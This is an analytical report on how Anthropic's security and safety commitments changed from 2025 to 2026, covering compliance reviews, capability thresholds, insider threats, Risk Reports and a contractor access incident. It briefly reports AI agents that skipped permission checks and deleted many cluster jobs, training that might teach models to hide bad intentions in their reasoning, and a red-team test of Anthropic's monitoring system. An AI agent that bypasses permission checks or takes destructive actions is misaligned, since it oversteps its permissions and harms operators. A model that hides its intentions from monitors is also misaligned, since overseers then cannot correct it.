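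METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) recorded Anthropic's statement that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them. The review used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions by the models themselves, so the statement does not show whether anyone had reported noncompliance in protecting model weights from human thieves.

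Anthropic had also disclosed its own failures in October 2024, when it reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and, in the same update, extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Because Anthropic admitted these failures, its not reporting a security breach in May 2025 is slight evidence that there was none. The evidence is only slight because a late test is much less embarrassing to admit than inadequate protection of a potentially dangerous model.

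The policy's main outside check was the annual third-party review. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which establishes whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which considers whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. Anthropic had committed only to a procedural compliance review, so the reviewer would not examine whether the company's security would stop a criminal group.

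Anthropic did not promise to publish the result of its annual compliance review, and appears never to have done so. As of 26 May 2026, it had listed no completed review on its policy updates page. In its Transparency Hub, updated on 23 July, Anthropic (2026) described its anonymous reporting channel and independent cybersecurity assessments, but mentioned no completed compliance review in its accounts of risk assessment and public reporting. GovAI found that Anthropic had kept the annual review in its 2026 policy. Outsiders do not know whether a reviewer examined the events of May 2025.

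Homewood and colleagues describe several levels of disclosure, from acknowledging that a review took place to publishing a detailed report. Under their most modest proposal, Anthropic would only acknowledge the review. They say companies hesitate to go further because a reviewer who learns about their defences can leak or misuse that knowledge. One study they cite found 247 security incidents linked to third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

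Stein-Perlman had called for stronger outside auditing in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, complaining that important decisions were left largely to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. An Anthropic employee replied that no outside organisation could yet do such an audit. That was a reasonable objection to auditing assessments of a new model's dangers, because the methods were still immature. It was less convincing for security, where Homewood and colleagues could name established auditors such as NCC Group and Mandiant.

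METR's review a year later showed that an outsider with access could lead Anthropic to re-examine its claims. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and answered a list of questions about its models. It first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the models to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

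That review also had limits. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee to check Anthropic's answers. Anthropic could inspect the review for confidential information before publication, though it requested no changes. Still, the exchange corrected a mistaken answer that nobody could have detected from the published documents.

Even a reviewer limited to procedure could answer much of Greenblatt's question by establishing when Anthropic made its capability decision, when the board approved the new footnote, and whether the officers sent the board an interim security plan. Anthropic could publish those dates without revealing anything about its defences.

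## Capability triggers compared with published security goals

The dispute over Anthropic's compliance in 2025 arose because its policy tied security requirements to model capability. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a Capability Threshold, it had to protect the model's weights to a stated standard. Anthropic dropped most of this system in February 2026. It now publishes security goals, reports on its risks and safeguards every few months, and recommends stronger protections for the industry without promising to adopt them alone.

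Anthropic has raised its security standard because of a capability threshold only once, for Claude Opus 4, so the 2025 activation is the main evidence of how capability-triggered security works in practice.

### What the trigger achieved

Supporters of capability triggers argue that they match the burden of protection to the danger. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that risk governance should be "proportional". The activation met that aim for the deployment safeguards, because the company could run its new classifiers on Opus 4 and leave them off the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, sparing its customers the false alarms.

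Security costs are harder to divide between models. An allowlist on an engineer's laptop protects every model the engineer works with, and a limit on outbound data protects everything in the same cluster. Exempting Sonnet 4 probably saved little once Anthropic had built these controls for Opus 4. A security trigger therefore mostly determines when a company starts paying for security controls.

When Anthropic announced its new policy in 2026, it wrote that it had been able to implement ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". But when it activated them in 2025, the standard no longer covered engineers with access to the weights. Measures against those engineers can slow research considerably, so the 2025 activation does not show how much the broader standard would have burdened the company's operations.

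A capability trigger also sets a deadline for safeguards. Anthropic called this an "internal forcing function" because people across the company have a reason to finish a safeguard if a model cannot launch without it. It gave the example of the classifiers it developed to meet the Deployment Standard.

The evidence for security is more mixed. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of planned controls, which included requiring a colleague's approval for access to model weights and allowing only approved software on staff devices. It had both in place seven months later. Holden Karnofsky thought the company would have met the final standard even without its limits on outbound data. If he was right, meeting the deadline did not require one of the most useful controls, although the attention the deadline brought to security may have helped.

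### Where the trigger fell short

Critics object that nobody can measure the thresholds well enough to rely on them. Within the company, Anthropic dealt with this by treating an unresolved result as if the model had reached the threshold. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act, but it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and could not make a strong public case about a danger it had not confirmed. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

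A trigger that applies when a model's capabilities are in doubt also becomes less selective as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic required ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and the less capable Sonnet 4.6, but not for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Security can also take longer to build than a model. Suppose a developer needs 18 months to secure its weights against its own engineers, and its tests give six months' warning that a model is near a threshold. The developer will be a year late and must stop, rely on stopgaps or lower the standard. Karnofsky thought protection against technically sophisticated staff was unrealistic in the time Anthropic had, so something like this probably happened in 2025.

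Anthropic's policy addressed this problem for AI research by setting an early-warning point at which ASL-3 security should be nearly ready. The policy set no such point for weapons, but the company decided after Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prepare anyway. A developer could do better by starting its security work at a much lower level of capability. It would sometimes pay for protection before needing it, but that is a smaller loss than an irreversible theft.

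A company can amend its own security promises, as Anthropic did eight days before releasing Opus 4. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. He accepted loosening a rule on good evidence, but wanted a much higher bar for changes made when a release or similar event was pending.

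Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects developers to rewrite or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model is below the threshold. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made good decisions about what to release. If he is right, outsiders are relying on managers' judgement at the time, which the commitments were supposed to constrain.

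Oliver Habryka had long had a different complaint, that Anthropic's security promises were unrealistically demanding. If he is right, the main mistake was promising too much, since a company will eventually break or amend a promise it can't keep, whether or not the promise depends on a capability test. Anthropic's later statements about insiders support his view.

### What Anthropic put in its place

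Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, bases the change on a collective-action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all leading developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

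In its announcement, Anthropic also gave as reasons that governments had been slow to act and that it doubted it could meet the requirements of the higher safety levels alone. It cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Critics of the May 2025 revision suspected Anthropic of redefining ASL-3 to make compliance easy.

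Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. He was right about the policy's wording, but the impression that it was binding was useful, because a public promise puts little pressure on a company if nobody believes it.

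The new policy's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and other safeguards. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments" and that it will openly grade its progress. It also says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. This addresses the main suspicion about the 2025 footnote, though Anthropic promises only to try.

One of the easier goals to assess was to launch "moonshot" research projects on protecting information from the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched them, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Launching the projects does not show that the weights have become harder to steal.

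The company set a better test for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of matching or exceeding the combined abilities of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings with those from bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October. A comparable security goal would measure how far a tester with an engineer's access could get towards copying the model weights.

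The second new element is a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, commits the company to keeping its practices in line with the safeguards described in these reports, or else tracking and reporting noteworthy changes. The company must also report changes to the Roadmap and any goals it missed. Anthropic can therefore still weaken a control, but if the change is noteworthy, failing to report it would break the policy.

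The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve the reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if Anthropic's decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the same risk anyway. Under the policy, staff can report possible breaches to more than one person, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But the fully unredacted reports previously went to all staff with regular clearance, and since July Anthropic has only had to give them to a group of at least 200 employees.

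Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions prevent an outside researcher from judging the conclusions. A model is highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The reviewers receive a copy with only legally necessary redactions, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their comments. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review, but The Next Web reported that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

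Anthropic's first Risk Report shows why outside review is useful. In it, the company judged the risk from automated research to be very low. METR reviewed that section with access to non-public material and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. METR could publish this disagreement but could not make Anthropic change its decision.

GovAI considered it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. It hoped other developers would adopt roadmaps and Risk Reports, but worried that they might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything to compensate. In its view, whether the rewrite does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other developers respond.

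### How the policy now treats insiders

Anthropic uses a table to list its own plan for each kind of dangerous capability alongside recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The matching industry recommendation is to take precautions against "opportunistic theft", with no mention of insiders.

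The table addresses insiders in its section on automated research, where Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. Controls should restrict employees and contractors, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. The recommendation covers misuse of internal tools and tampering with models as well as theft. It is broader than the old promise about insiders and was already in version 3.0.

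But Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. For the same threshold, it plans to complete the moonshot security projects and reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. Such monitoring could reveal or discourage a theft, but Anthropic does not promise in the plan to prevent one.

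The policy is slightly ambiguous about whether this plan is binding. A footnote describes the company's column of the table as a summary of "commitments", but the column draws on Roadmap goals, which Anthropic describes as nonbinding targets. The description of the Roadmap goals is more specific and therefore the better guide, so monitoring insiders is a goal rather than a binding commitment.

| Provision | Insiders with access to the weights | Status |
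|---|---|---|
| Current ASL-3 protections | Excluded | Anthropic commits to maintaining the protections |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring | Included | Public goal |
| Industry recommendation for automated research | Included, up to the chief executive | No unilateral commitment |
| Rules that depend on competitors | Included through the recommendation | Conditional commitment |

The last row could make the recommendation stronger. If Anthropic has developed or will soon develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the danger "along the lines of" its recommendations, and delay development if necessary. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. Both conditions are hard to establish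 because developers keep many of their models and defences secret.

The recommended security level for automated research is roughly RAND's SL4, but developers in a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. That might exempt cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft, which both develop models and host Claude. This is close to the explicit exemption Habryka wanted, but it depends on a regime that does not yet exist.

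Anthropic's recommendations will achieve little unless other developers act on them. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. The 2025 versions of both frameworks still linked security to capability. Google DeepMind recommended security levels based on RAND's scale, around SL2 for help with weapons and SL3 or SL4 for automated AI research, depending on the level of automation. These levels are the easiest to compare with an outside benchmark, but they were only recommendations. OpenAI used firmer wording. It required a "High" standard of security for models with "High" capability, and said it would halt development of models with "Critical" capability until it had specified an adequate standard. However, OpenAI judged its own compliance, as Anthropic does.

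### What the Risk Reports say about the weights

Anthropic applied the new policy to all its models in February 2026, including those it had released under earlier versions. Its first Risk Report still excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, in almost the same words as version 2.2.

Anthropic's explanation for not protecting against engineers with access changed. In May 2025 the company argued that the dangers did not warrant such protection. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against these engineers and against highly capable states required "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both explanations can be true, but the later one concerns what Anthropic could do. It is the clearest published sign that the company could not have credibly promised to stop engineers with access.

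The August report kept the same exclusion. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, itself included, could yet defend against sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. It also gave three reasons why protecting weights is getting harder:

- New computing capacity comes from providers with uneven security, which gives attackers more places to try.
- Models improve faster than defences, so the attackers who want them become more sophisticated.
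- Stricter customer checks and other measures make it harder to exploit models through ordinary access, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

The growing appeal of theft weakens Anthropic's earlier argument that a jailbreak was the likelier way for people to get an unguarded model.

Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best released model at the time. Mowshowitz wrote that it would be extremely bad if someone stole it, and objected that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions. His objection is reasonable, since such a model is worth much more to a thief than Opus 4 was.

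### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

Contractors at data-labelling firms accessed Anthropic's models without permission, using an API key they had obtained through a flaw in a data-collection platform. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outsider's tip.

According to The Next Web, this route was open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks. The contractors had worked through the vendors' environment, not the service ordinary customers use.

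Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agreed that the contractors were unlikely to have been working on biological weapons. He worried more about distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, but it requires a large number of answers, and Anthropic can stop supplying them.

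News organisations had reported unauthorised access to Mythos the same month. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which cites Bloomberg, attributes the access partly to knowledge from a data breach. A security specialist quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) called access controls "a policy, not an architecture". These articles are probably about the contractors, although they describe the method differently. If so, the public first learned of the incident from journalists, almost four months before the August report.

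The incident is better evidence about Anthropic's detection than about its protection of weights. The contractors never reached the systems that held the weights, so they did not test the approval rules or the limits on outbound data. Anthropic responded quickly, but only after someone else told it about a route that had been open for weeks. A similar delay in noticing a theft of weights would have been much worse.

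### What self-reporting caught and missed

Anthropic's August report disclosed several failures that outsiders could hardly have discovered. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind because the company had revealed alarming information that it did not have to publish. These disclosures are the best evidence for the new scheme. Under the old policy, Anthropic had published much less about how its safeguards failed in practice.

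The reports also show that Anthropic can overlook a gap in its safeguards for months. It published its February report during the eleven-month gap in its biological classifiers. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later admitted, according to The Next Web, that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company raised its February rating of the risk from very low to low and concluded that similar problems were now more likely.

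ai.rud.is describes another failure, closer to the problem of insiders, in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log or automatically monitor this employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

Anthropic noticed the deletion because the jobs disappeared. Someone quietly copying something would not have left such an obvious sign. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. However, it has not yet reached its goal of having "eyes on everything", because its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

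An outside tester from METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. According to Mowshowitz, none was as severe as those the company already knew about. That suggests Anthropic's staff understood the system's faults fairly well but had left worse ones unfixed.

Anthropic may also have missed one of its new deadlines. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the policy required the company, when it released Mythos Preview, to explain how the model changed its risk analysis, and that partners had access well before the explanation appeared on 7 April. The argument depends on whether giving a model to selected partners counts as releasing it. Version 3.4 requires such an explanation when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a significantly more capable model, and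 also within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

None of these disclosures shows whether an engineer with access could copy the weights. Self-reporting works best for failures that have already left evidence, whereas testing the defences could reveal a weakness before anyone exploited it.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

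Anthropic still has thresholds in its policy and continues to revise them. In version 3.0, the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams. Since May 2026, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic believes its models may significantly help such teams but do not meet the new definition. Anthropic said it changed the definition to better track the danger. That may be so, but the change also delayed the point at which its own recommendations would call for security around SL4.

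Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus that bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress, not on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it was uncertain but did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

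The rules on outside review apply to a model that crosses the threshold, so a finding about the company's expected progress may not activate them. The rules about competitors also cover a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but only if the other conditions hold. Anthropic had planned to finish its moonshot security projects and its monitoring of insiders by the time its models reached the threshold. In August, Mowshowitz thought it was not close to finishing everything it had planned for that point. The new scheme still contains a capability trigger, but reaching the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to protect the weights against engineers with access.

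Anthropic can choose to go further than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Pausing releases limits what customers can do with a new model, but an engineer with access could still steal its weights from Anthropic's systems.
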